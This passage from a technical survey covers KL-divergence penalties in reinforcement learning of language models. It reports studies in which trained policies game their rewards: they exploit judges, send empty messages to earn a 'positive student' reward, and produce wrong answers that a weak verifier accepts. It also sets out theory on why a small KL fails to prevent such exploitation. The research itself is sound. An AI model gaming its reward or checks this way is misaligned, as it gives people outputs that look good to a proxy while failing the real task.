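4. Restore the weights and update them with the first gradient plus γ times the estimate.

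The second gradient adds little time because generating text takes most of the time in each step. In one set of mathematics runs, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the second gradient lengthened the update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

### The AlpacaFarm comparison

A second experiment by Ackermann and colleagues directly addresses whether the penalty does more than stop training early, which the GSM8K test doesn't settle. They trained reward models on GPT-4.1-Nano's preferences between responses to AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The gold measure was the share of test prompts on which GPT-4.1-Nano preferred the policy's response to a reference response. They tuned the strength of each method and stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training.

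| Regularization | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Runs with no penalty scored 4 to 9 points lower here than runs with the penalty. The two should have matched if the penalty were only a form of early stopping. Runs that reset the reference model during training scored within 4 points of runs with the fixed penalty at every size.

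Ackermann and colleagues repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment from the start with three different initial policies and reward models. With the KL penalty, win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%. Gradient regularization scored 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points higher. The quality of the initial policy and reward model mattered more than the choice between the two methods.

### What could explain the disagreement

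| Experiment | Source of the proxy reward | Gold measure | β | Result of adding the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward model | Larger reward model | Several values | Same gold reward at equal KL |
| Liu and colleagues | Judge without reasoning | gpt-oss-120b | 0.001 to 0.1 | Similar hacking at every value |
| Ackermann and colleagues, GSM8K | Judge that sees the answer | Exact check | 0.05 | 1.9% rises to 55.5% for the larger model |
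| Ackermann and colleagues, AlpacaFarm | Reward model | GPT-4.1-Nano | Tuned | 4 to 9 points higher |

Part of the disagreement arises because the experiments compare different things. The 1.9% on GSM8K was measured after the collapse. In the runs with the smaller model, accuracy peaked early and then fell, so an earlier checkpoint would have scored higher. That result fits the early-stopping account, in which a penalty greatly affects where a run ends, but the AlpacaFarm result does not.

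The algorithms also differ in what else limits the policy. PPO took several steps on each batch in the 2022 experiments, and Liu and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 responses into four updates, so clipping could restrain the later steps. Ackermann and colleagues made one update per batch, so only the KL penalty restrained the policy, as in the DeepSeekMath run, and the penalty could help more. This may explain why the AlpacaFarm and 2022 results differ, but it can't fully explain the results with judges, because clipping did not stop the hacking that Liu and colleagues saw.

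GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which may have weakened the penalty in the judge sweep. Once nearly every response scores close to 9, that standard deviation may be only 0.1, and a β of 0.1 then restrains the policy only as much as a β of 0.01 would without the division. Ackermann and colleagues used a variant of GRPO that omits this step, so their penalty did not weaken as scores converged.

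The kind of error in the proxy probably matters most. On GSM8K, one step on the judge's scale adds 0.5 reward, which at β = 0.05 offsets a 10-nat drop in log-probability under the reference model in the tilted distribution. A response full of invented tags could easily be more than 10 nats less likely than an ordinary solution, and the larger model already produced correct solutions often. In open-ended writing, a judge may overrate responses that are already likely under the reference model, such as long or flattering ones, and the penalty barely discourages those. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both kinds of task with the same algorithm, judge and range of β.

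### Image generators

Work on image generators also supports a penalty whose strength changes during training. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rewards that measure whether a picture matches its prompt or contains legible text. A model can raise either score while its pictures get worse in other respects. Many efficient methods in this field compare the model with a reference that is updated along with it during training, which lets the model drift far from its starting point.

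Zhu and colleagues keep the moving reference but add a KL penalty toward the original pretrained model. They adapt the penalty's strength to the reward so that the model learns quickly at first and has less freedom to exploit the reward later. They report less reward hacking on measures of human preference not used in training. Their method also changes the loss and how it samples training images, so comparisons with other methods can't isolate the penalty's contribution to the improvement.

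## Why a small KL does not guarantee good behavior

The usual reason for expecting the penalty to help is an argument with two premises:

- The proxy reward is accurate on the text that the reference model writes.
- A policy with a small KL from the reference model writes the same kind of text.

If both premises are true, the proxy stays accurate on the policy's text, and raising the proxy score raises true quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes this as the main purpose of the penalty in RLHF. However, either premise can fail while the measured KL stays small.

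### A rare response with a large error

The premise about the policy's text fails because the KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. Suppose the reference model gives a bad response a probability of one in a million, and the proxy scores it 1,000 points too high. The policy gives that response one time in a hundred and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its KL is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

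The expected proxy reward rises by about 10, and at β = 1 the KL penalty subtracts only 0.08. The proxy would still have looked accurate before fine-tuning, because its average error on the reference model's text is 0.001 and a test on 10,000 samples has only a 1% chance of including the bad response.

The harm from a rare bad response depends on what the response does. A garbled answer to one prompt in a hundred is a nuisance, but an agent that deletes a user's files in one task in a hundred is unusable.

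With a fixed β of 1, the optimal policy would give the bad response almost every time, rather than 1% of the time, because the tilted distribution multiplies that response's probability by e^1000 before renormalizing. The KL would then be 13.8 nats. The 1% case applies to runs that hold the KL near a small target.

### The heavy-tail theorem

Kwa and colleagues generalize the example. They call a distribution of rewards heavy-tailed if the chance of a very high reward shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

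e^(ax) · P(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0

Suppose the proxy reward is heavy-tailed over the reference model's responses and has a finite average. Then for any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy with an expected proxy reward above M and a KL from the reference model below ε.

One can construct such a policy by choosing a threshold t and raising the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t. Those responses add at least about c to the expected reward, and the KL is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(reward > t)). The KL approaches zero as t increases if the reward has a heavy tail, because the logarithm then grows more slowly than t, but it doesn't shrink if the tail is exponential, because the logarithm grows as fast as t. The table shows the KL in nats for c = 10.

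| Threshold t | New chance of scoring above t | KL if P(reward > t) = 1/t³ | KL if P(reward > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 9.99 |

If the heavy tail comes from errors in the proxy and true quality has a light tail, a policy's proxy reward can grow without limit while its true quality ends up no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. A heavy tail also makes the normalizer Z(x) of the tilted distribution infinite, so the penalized objective has no optimum at any β.

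The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the KL would both grow, in which case true quality might still improve. They are more worried about runs that cap the KL or adjust β to reach a target KL. Suppose rare, overrated responses contribute 10 points of expected reward and ordinary good answers contribute 1. A policy that has to reduce its KL loses 5 points by halving the rate of overrated responses, but at most 1 point by giving up quality everywhere else, so it would tend to sacrifice quality. This argument relies on a toy model and makes the outcome plausible without proving it.

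If the reward is bounded, a small increase in a response's probability can't raise the expected reward without limit. For example, if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, raising one response's probability to 1% adds at most 0.01 to the expected reward. But clipping the reward to bound it has a drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped profits would have no more reason to avoid an enormous loss than a large one if both were past the clipping limit.

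### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores on 16,000 responses from a Llama 2 chat model looked approximately normal, which implies a light tail. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens also looked normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a language model's output.

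Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that maximize Starling's score. The best one scored 2.24, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same KL, a policy could instead produce only the top-scoring 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's responses, which would raise the reward far more. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse errors elsewhere.

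Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is light-tailed, a bounded KL allows only a bounded gain in reward, and that this gain approaches zero as the KL does. They also show that if true quality and the proxy's error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero, so a weak penalty is safe under these conditions.

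The independence condition is hard to relax. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact when quality is above 1 or below −1, and otherwise has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but a proxy score of 10 is far more likely to come from an ordinary response with an error of about 9 than from a response whose quality is 10. Selecting for higher scores therefore can't raise quality much above 1.

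This kind of dependence could reconcile the light tails with the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues consider it the best explanation, but they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

### When the reference model is itself a guess

Reference models learn from human text, but they only predict what people would write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that a careful predictor can't rule out much in an unfamiliar situation, so it gives some probability to actions that no person would take. Reinforcement learning can then amplify those actions even if the KL stays small.

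A policy can have a small KL from the reference model and still behave very differently from the people the model imitates. Suppose people never take a certain harmful action, and the reference model gives it a probability of 1% but otherwise matches their behavior. The KL from the people to the reference model is 0.01 nats, so the model is a good imitation. A policy that takes the action half the time has a KL of 1.6 nats from the reference model, but its KL from the people is infinite because they never take that action.

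Their main theorem concerns an idealized predictor, Solomonoff induction, which combines the predictions of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. The argument has four steps:

1. Take any program that predicts the human demonstrators well, and choose an event that has never happened.
2. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until that event, and afterward predicts reward-maximizing behavior.
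3. Both programs fit all past data equally well, so no amount of that data changes their relative weights. Each extra bit of code halves the second program's weight.
4. An agent that waits for the event and then switches to maximizing reward has a KL no larger than the number of extra bits.

Suppose the switch takes 20 bits to describe. The predictor would then give the new behavior a weight of at least about one in a million, and switching to it completely would add at most 13.9 nats to the total KL divergence, however long the agent kept it up. More training data helps only if it includes simple events that had never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

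No real model performs Solomonoff induction, so "RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" also reports an experiment. A policy played a teacher in a conversation, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral-8x7B's base model played the student and also served as the reference. With a fixed β, the policy either ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy or learned nothing, so the experiment used a policy network whose total KL over the 256-token episode could not exceed a set limit.

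With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student also replied with empty messages, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5 each time. Much of the policy's KL came from the first few empty replies, after which the base model also assigned high probability to more of them. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more rewards. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the base model's teaching to the trained policy's in 89% of comparisons, and in 85% when the limit was 10 nats.

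At the same total KL, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones, although their KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to track the total KL rather than the KL per token. The experiment supports the claim that a policy can redirect a base model into a simple, unhumanlike pattern with only a small KL. It doesn't test the theorem's assumption that reward-maximizing behavior is simple because it maximizes reward.

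Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. If two plausible models give three actions probabilities of (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the reference uses (0.5, 0.2, 0) and assigns the remaining 0.3 to asking a person for help. If the true model of the demonstrator is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL from this reference is never smaller than its KL from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. But nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a language model, and Cohen and colleagues warn that a few separately trained models might miss an important possibility.

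### A limit on distance, not direction

Verifiable rewards are bounded, but the check can still accept wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze a verifier that accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones. If exact gradient ascent starts at the reference model, the penalized objective never falls, and the reward can rise by at most 1 − p₀, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate. This gives a limit on the KL, and Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on the change in the probability of accepted errors:

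KL ≤ (1 − p₀)/β

change in error probability ≤ √(KL/2)

With p₀ = 0.6 and β = 0.04, the KL can reach 10 nats. The second limit already allows a change of 100 percentage points at 2 nats, so it is useless above that. Guaranteeing a change of at most 5 points with this limit requires a KL of at most 0.005 nats per response, which is so small that the policy could hardly learn anything.

The limit also applies equally to increases and decreases in errors. Suppose the verifier accepts two different answers to a question, only one of which is correct. The training code receives the same responses and rewards whichever answer is correct, so it makes the same update. An update that favors the correct answer would therefore favor the wrong one if the other answer were correct. Moya and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that no method relying only on the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer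 accepted errors without losing correct answers. The result also covers the KL penalty, which adds only a comparison with the reference model. The penalty can still help on tasks where the reference model happens to favor correct answers.

Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then audited accepted responses for full correctness and used the results to train the model away from the errors. Accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

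### Inheriting the reference model's mistakes

The tilted distribution would have differed from the result of GRPO. Before GRPO, the Qwen model had trained on equal numbers of correct answers and wrong answers that were also accepted. Since both earn the same reward, the tilted distribution would have kept the model's original ratio between them, and about half of the accepted answers would have been correct.

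*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines the effect of the KL penalty when a verifier accepts some wrong answers. If a reference model is correct 20% of the time and gives a wrong but accepted answer 5% of the time, one in five accepted answers is wrong. The penalty keeps that proportion from rising or falling, so the optimal policy's accuracy can't exceed 80% at any β above zero.

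They tested both possibilities with a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. The verifier accepted one wrong answer to each problem, and about 13% of the base model's accepted answers were wrong. The result of training without a penalty depended on how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer:

- When each problem had its own, the share of wrong answers fell to 2.5% and accuracy reached 97%. The same weights serve all problems, so every problem that rejected a particular wrong answer made it less likely elsewhere too.
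- When all problems shared one, the share averaged 16%, with large differences between runs. With sampled GRPO instead of exact gradients, it rose by 66 percentage points.

A strong penalty hurt accuracy in the first situation. Raising β to 0.3 returned the share of wrong answers to the base model's level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. With 13% of answers wrong, accuracy could not have exceeded 87% even if the verifier had accepted every response. In the GRPO runs with a shared wrong answer, by contrast, returning to the base model's mix would have been a large improvement.

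Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers during supervised training. Whether training raised or lowered the share of wrong answers sometimes depended on the learning rate. The rule about the optimum is a theorem that holds for models of any size. How real training departs from it in a large model is still an open question.

### Penalizing the ratio itself

The forum post *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty* suggests addressing the heavy-tail problem by capping the probability ratio. If no response could become more than 100 times as likely as under the reference model, the one-in-a-million response could reach a probability of only one in 10,000 and would add 0.1 to the expected reward instead of 10.

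*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) uses a smoother version of this idea, replacing the KL with the chi-squared divergence. This is half the average squared difference between the ratio and 1 over the reference model's responses. For the policy with the bad response, the KL is 0.08 but the chi-squared divergence is about 50. At β = 1, a chi-squared penalty would limit that response's probability to about 0.001.

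This divergence suits the problem because it limits how much the proxy's error can grow:

average error under policy ≤ √( E_policy[π_θ/π_ref] · E_reference[error²] )

The average ratio in the first factor equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence. In the example, the average ratio is 101 and the mean squared error under the reference model is 1, so the limit on the average error is 10.05. The actual average error is 10. A small chi-squared divergence therefore keeps the proxy accurate if the mean squared error on the reference model's text is small. A small KL does not guarantee this, because the average ratio can still be very large. In the heavy-tailed column of the earlier table, the KL falls from 1.06 in the first row to 0.02 in the last, while the average ratio rises from about 10,000 to about a million.

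Huang and colleagues build chi-squared regularization into direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their method, χPO, replaces the log-ratio in DPO's loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. The logarithm keeps some KL regularization, so the optimal policy never gives any response zero probability.

χPO's shortfall against any chosen policy provably shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, and depends on how well the data cover that one policy. Comparable guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every policy the network could represent. With enough comparisons, χPO therefore does about as well as the best policy that the data cover well.

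The guarantee requires that the comparisons come from the reference model's responses and follow the logistic preference model, that the network can represent the optimum, and that the rewards implied by the policies stay within a fixed range. The best β also depends on quantities that Huang and colleagues don't know how to estimate from data. The limit contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest true reward. For R = 5, that factor is about 22,000.

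Chi-squared regularization also makes rare good answers harder to learn. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, a response can become at most roughly 11 times as likely as under the reference model, compared with about 22,000 times under a KL penalty. A correct solution that the reference model produces 1% of the time could rise to at most about 11%.

### Penalizing only doubtful samples

A penalty on every response also holds back those that the proxy scores correctly. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, apply the KL penalty only to samples whose reward looks suspicious. They work with image generators and compare the proxy's ranking of each image with the rankings of two other reward models:

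1. For each reward model, calculate the share of the batch that the image beats.
2. Subtract the average share for the two other models from the share for the proxy.
3. Apply the KL penalty to the images with the largest differences, about 10% of the batch.

An image that beats 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 20% and 30% on the other models has a difference of 0.70, so it probably receives the penalty. If it instead beats 90% and 80% on the other models, the difference is 0.10, and its probability can probably still increase.

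He et al. report less reward hacking, as judged by measures not used in training, without slower learning. They also update the reference model during training and reward varied images, so the selective penalty may not account for the whole improvement. They tested only image generators.

Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, GARDO uses information from outside the proxy. Moya and colleagues show that any guarantee of fewer errors requires such information. GARDO assumes that the other reward models don't make the same mistakes as the proxy. This assumption is reasonable when the proxy checks only whether the text in a picture is legible and the others score how the picture looks. It is less safe with several language-model judges, which can share a weakness.

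## Choosing the reference model

When two responses earn the same reward, the reference model alone determines which is more likely under the optimal policy. The choice of reference is therefore part of the objective, even when developers treat it as a default. Computing the penalty requires only the reference model's probabilities, so the reference doesn't have to be the model that training started from.

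### The fixed options

Besta and colleagues say the reference is usually the checkpoint saved right after supervised fine-tuning. This suits training from human feedback because it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The KL divergence also starts at zero, so the penalty has no effect until the policy changes.

Some runs skip supervised fine-tuning and start reinforcement learning from the raw base model, which then also serves as the reference. A base model may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer, so it may rarely use the required answer format. Suppose it uses the format 5% of the time. A policy that always uses it then has a KL of at least log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, from the format alone. With a fine-tuned reference that already uses the format 95% of the time, the minimum is 0.05 nats. At β = 0.04 this gap changes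 the KL penalty by only 0.12, but at β = 1 it could outweigh the reward for a correct answer.

A stronger reference model raises the accuracy the policy can reach under a given KL penalty. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and β = 1. The optimal policy is then correct 54% of the time if the reference is correct 30% of the time, and 80% if the reference is correct 60% of the time. Reaching 80% with the weaker reference would require lowering β to 0.44. As β grows, the optimal policy approaches the reference, so a very large β leaves the policy almost unchanged if the reference is a copy of the starting model, but makes it imitate the reference if that is a stronger model.

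Developers can also build a reference by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models into one, called a model soup. *SALSA* (2024) used a soup as the reference in PPO. The soup already earned more reward than the individual models before reinforcement learning began, and the policy could move further from it in KL. The resulting policies had higher win rates than those from ordinary PPO, and averaging more models raised win rates further. Since the soup was better to begin with, these gains fit the stronger-reference explanation and don't show that averaging has a special benefit.

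### Reference strength in preference optimization

Most controlled tests of the reference model come from direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO rearranges the formula for the tilted distribution so that a response's reward equals β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. It then trains the policy on pairs of responses so that this implied reward is higher for the preferred one:

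loss = −log σ( β · (Δ_θ − Δ_ref) )

Δ_θ is the policy's log-probability for the preferred response minus its log-probability for the rejected one. Δ_ref is the corresponding difference for the reference model.

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on 64,000 preference pairs. They measured length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. With each starting model as its own reference, a KL penalty weight β of 0.01 or 0.02 worked best, well below the 0.1 that earlier projects had used. Weakening the penalty further, from 0.01 to 0.005, lowered the Mistral model's score from 16.25 to 12.36, and the Tulu model produced degenerate text.

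They also tried two less informative references. The first was a uniform policy, which is equivalent to dropping the reference from the loss and rewarding entropy. Its best Mistral score was 12.84, and responses were about twice as long as with ordinary DPO. The second was the starting model's probability for the response without the prompt, and its best score was 13.63. Both scored lower than the starting model with the prompt included, which reached 16.25.

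Next they replaced the reference with stronger models. The table gives the best score for each combination, with the β that produced it.

| Reference model | Its own score | Mistral 7B (7.57 before DPO) | Tulu 2 7B (8.50 before DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's starting model | | 16.25 (β = 0.01) | 10.46 (β = 0.02) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.55 | 20.25 (β = 1) | 7.85 (β = 1) |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 34.40 | 15.37 (β = 0.01) | 11.17 (β = 1) |

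A stronger reference helped only within a model family. Mistral 7B improved with the Mistral reference, and Tulu, which derives from Llama 2, improved slightly with Llama 3. Liu and colleagues infer that the reference has to resemble the policy, perhaps in architecture or pretraining data, but four combinations are little evidence for this. The best result, 20.25, is also slightly below the reference model's 20.55, so the policy may have mostly learned to imitate its reference. A much larger β worked best in both successful cases, which is consistent with imitation.

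In a further test, Liu and colleagues trained the original Mistral model again, using the version they had already trained with DPO as the reference. The new model scored 16.75, against 16.24 for its reference, which is harder to explain as imitation.

*Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen et al., 2025) turns this into a method. It trains a model once, freezes the result as the reference, and then trains the original model again on the same pairs. Each pair's gradient is weighted by σ(β · (Δ_ref − Δ_θ)). If the policy and reference start out identical, every weight starts at 0.5. With a trained reference and β = 0.05, a pair gets a weight of 0.62 if the reference's margin is 10 nats larger than the policy's, and 0.38 if it is 10 nats smaller. The second run therefore gives more weight to pairs that the first run learned well.

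Across four models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, this method raised length-adjusted win rates by 2.5 points on average. The extra computation doesn't account for the gain, because with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one pass of DPO scored 36.3 and two passes scored 35.2, while the new method scored 39.3. Pan and colleagues also found that a trained reference generally worked best with a larger β, which agrees with the earlier sweep.

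A stronger reference can still be wrong about individual pairs. Suppose β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ_θ = −1. The policy still prefers the rejected response, but less strongly than the reference does, so the pair's weight has already fallen to 0.12. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. Yuan, Yu and colleagues found that even a reference trained on preferences ranked about 45% of the training pairs incorrectly.

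The fix replaces Δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative, which raises the weight in the example to 0.73. In tests with two Llama 3 models, the full method scored 8.9 points above standard DPO on average. Removing the stronger reference model from the same family lowered the score by 4.1 points. The fix relies on the preference labels being right. If a label is wrong and the reference model correctly favors the other response, the method gives the wrong label more weight.

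Later work therefore supports the finding that a stronger, related reference helps and allows a larger β. It doesn't test the compatibility claim, because both later studies used references from the policy's own family. It is less certain that having a reference helps at all. Pan and colleagues also tuned SimPO, which has no reference model. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires a minimum margin. It beat DPO by 2.6 and 9.9 points on models that had received only supervised fine-tuning, and lost by 2.5 and 0.5 points on models that their developers had already tuned to follow instructions. All of these studies used fixed sets of preference pairs, so they are indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own data.

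### Comparing only the correct answers

An ordinary reference model anchors wrong answers as well as right ones. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) removes the wrong answers from the comparison. For any policy π, let Z be its success rate on a prompt and let π⁺ be its distribution over verified-correct answers only, renormalized to sum to one. The method, called CoKL, uses the objective

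maximize Z_θ − β · KL( π_ref⁺ ‖ π_θ⁺ )

The reason this leaves the success rate free to rise is clear from splitting the full forward KL into three parts:

KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) = KL between the two success rates + Z_ref · KL(π_ref⁺ ‖ π_θ⁺) + (1 − Z_ref) · KL(π_ref⁻ ‖ π_θ⁻)

Here π⁻ is the distribution over wrong answers. CoKL keeps only the KL from the middle part. In the earlier example, A is wrong, B and C are correct, and the reference probabilities are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. If the policy moves to 0.04, 0.80 and 0.16, the full forward KL is 1.65 nats, but CoKL is zero because B is still five times as likely as C. If the policy instead moves to 0.04, 0.95 and 0.01, its success rate is the same, but CoKL is 0.32 nats because C now has almost no probability.

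For any β, the best policy under CoKL is the filtered model, which is the reference restricted to its correct answers and so has a 100% success rate. In the example, the best success rate at β = 1 is only 54% with the full reverse KL and 55% with the full forward KL. CoKL's advantage matters mainly when β is large, because at β = 0.1 the best success rate is above 99.9% with the reverse KL and 93% with the forward KL.

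The paper tests CoKL on Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on open-ended chat, with the mathematics-trained model as the reference. CoKL works as follows:

1. Before chat training, the reference model writes eight responses to each of 512 mathematics problems. A program checks them, and problems with no correct response drop out.
2. During chat training, each update also draws a few of these problems, and the policy writes eight new responses to each.
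3. The loss raises the probability of the stored correct responses and lowers that of the policy's own correct responses. The two effects cancel on average when the two distributions match.
4. If the policy gets all eight wrong, only the stored responses count, so the update teaches the policy to solve the problem again.

In the table, the mathematics score is average accuracy on three test sets, and the chat score comes from a learned reward model. Replay trains on the stored correct responses without lowering the probability of the policy's own responses.

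| Training | 0.6B: math | Chat | 1.7B: math | Chat | 4B: math | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before chat training | 45.9 | −12.9 | 58.6 | −8.9 | 69.8 | −5.1 |
| No penalty | 4.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 56.0 | 49.1 |
| Full reverse KL | 34.4 | 61.1 | 41.2 | 38.3 | 23.6 | 37.3 |
| Full forward KL | 35.8 | 67.6 | 52.1 | 36.6 | 62.3 | 50.0 |
| Replay | 36.8 | 69.3 | 52.2 | 36.7 | 62.2 | 51.1 |
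| CoKL | 36.4 | 74.4 | 52.5 | 38.1 | 62.2 | 51.3 |

Without a penalty, the smallest model lost nearly all its mathematical skill, forgetting far more than models did in the shorter runs with verifiable rewards described earlier. CoKL kept most of that skill and matched the run without a penalty on chat. Much of the retention apparently comes from practicing stored correct answers, since replay preserved about as much. CoKL's clearest gain over replay is 5 points of chat reward on the smallest model, and at 4 billion parameters the two are nearly equal. The reverse-KL results are hard to interpret because the 4-billion-parameter run lost more mathematical skill than the run without a penalty, and β was tuned only on the 1.7-billion-parameter model.

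Unlike the theory, these runs applied the reward to chat prompts and the penalty to mathematics problems, so nothing in the reward supported the mathematics success rate. If chat training halved the probability of every correct mathematical answer, the exact CoKL penalty would still be zero. The paper added a term to prevent such losses, but the term didn't consistently improve retention and lowered chat scores at every size.

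### Using the reference model to correct the policy

In Ma and colleagues' online refiner, described earlier, the reference model corrects the policy's responses, and a small supervised loss trains the policy on the corrections that earn more reward. For programming problems, the reference model's prompt also includes the original response's reward. This reward is −1 if the code doesn't compile, −0.6 if it crashes, and otherwise rises from −0.3 to 1 with the share of tests passed.

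In one case, the policy's program had an indexing error and earned −0.3. The reference model changed the faulty condition, and the revised program earned 1.0. The loss was close to zero on the shared tokens before the change and high afterward. An ordinary KL penalty would instead have depended on how far each token's probability had moved, whether or not the code was correct.

Ma and colleagues added the refiner to DAPO and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Average first-attempt accuracy on four Python benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% after training with DAPO alone, and 33.0% with the refiner added. The paper's headline gain of 30.8% is relative to the starting model, and the gain over DAPO alone is about 13%.

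Training took 48% longer, 26.3 hours instead of 17.8. Both methods ran for 150 iterations, so the comparison doesn't show what DAPO would have achieved with the extra time. The refiner also gives the policy a second attempt at each problem, written by a model that is given the first attempt's score. Some of the improvement may come from that information rather than from a better constraint.

### What a reference model costs

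PPO-based RLHF keeps four models in memory: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. GRPO with a programmatic reward needs only the policy and the reference, so removing the KL penalty leaves only the policy. A 7-billion-parameter reference takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A policy of the same size commonly takes about 112 gigabytes during training, because the optimizer stores several more numbers for each parameter. A 70-billion-parameter reference would take 140 gigabytes, more than the 7-billion-parameter policy.

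According to Besta and colleagues, developers often quantize the reference model, which means storing its weights at lower precision. At four bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model shrinks to 3.5 gigabytes. But rounding the weights slightly changes the model's probabilities, so the measured KL is not exactly zero before the first update. Developers who train only a small adapter on top of frozen weights don't need a second copy of the model, because they can switch the adapter off to get the reference probabilities.

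The reference model also has to process every response. This usually adds only modest time, because one forward pass covers all the tokens, whereas generating the response takes one pass per token. A fixed reference needs only one pass per response, even if PPO then makes several updates. In DPO, where the responses never change, developers can compute all the reference probabilities before training and then unload the model. CoKL also needs no reference model in memory during training, but it has to generate extra responses. On the smallest model, its first training step took 323 seconds, compared with 205 for GRPO without a penalty.

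A token-level penalty requires the policy and the reference to share a tokenizer. If one model treats "unhappy" as a single token and the other splits it into "un" and "happy", their token probabilities can't be compared one to one. DPO avoids this problem because it uses only the log-probabilities of whole responses. The Tulu model improved with a Llama 3 reference even though their tokenizers differ. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent would be to subtract k1 for the whole response from the reward. This loses the separate penalty for each token and rules out summing k3 or the full-distribution KL over positions.

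## Resetting the reference model during training

A reference model that suits the start of a run can limit the policy's improvement later. Some recipes therefore replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy during training, which is called a reference reset. If every round of training reached its exact optimum, i rounds at penalty strength β would produce the same policy as one round at β/i, so resetting would be equivalent to using a weaker penalty. Real training doesn't reach those optima, and in one set of experiments resets outperformed every fixed β tried.

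### How a fixed reference slows training

Close to the reference model, the gradient of the KL grows in proportion to how far the weights have moved. Zhang and Ba use this approximation to analyze training. Along one direction in weight space, a training step moves the policy by

α · ( g − β · λ · δ )

Here α is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the reward, δ is the distance from the reference model, and λ measures how sharply the KL rises in that direction. If g stays constant and α · β · λ is 0.01, each step is 1% shorter than the one before. The step length falls to 37% of its initial value after 100 steps and to 2% after 400. The policy never gets further than g/(βλ) from the reference model. Halving β doubles that distance but only postpones the slowdown.

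A reset works as follows:

1. The policy trains for some number of steps with a penalty toward the current reference model.
2. The training code copies the policy's weights over the reference model's. The policy itself doesn't change.
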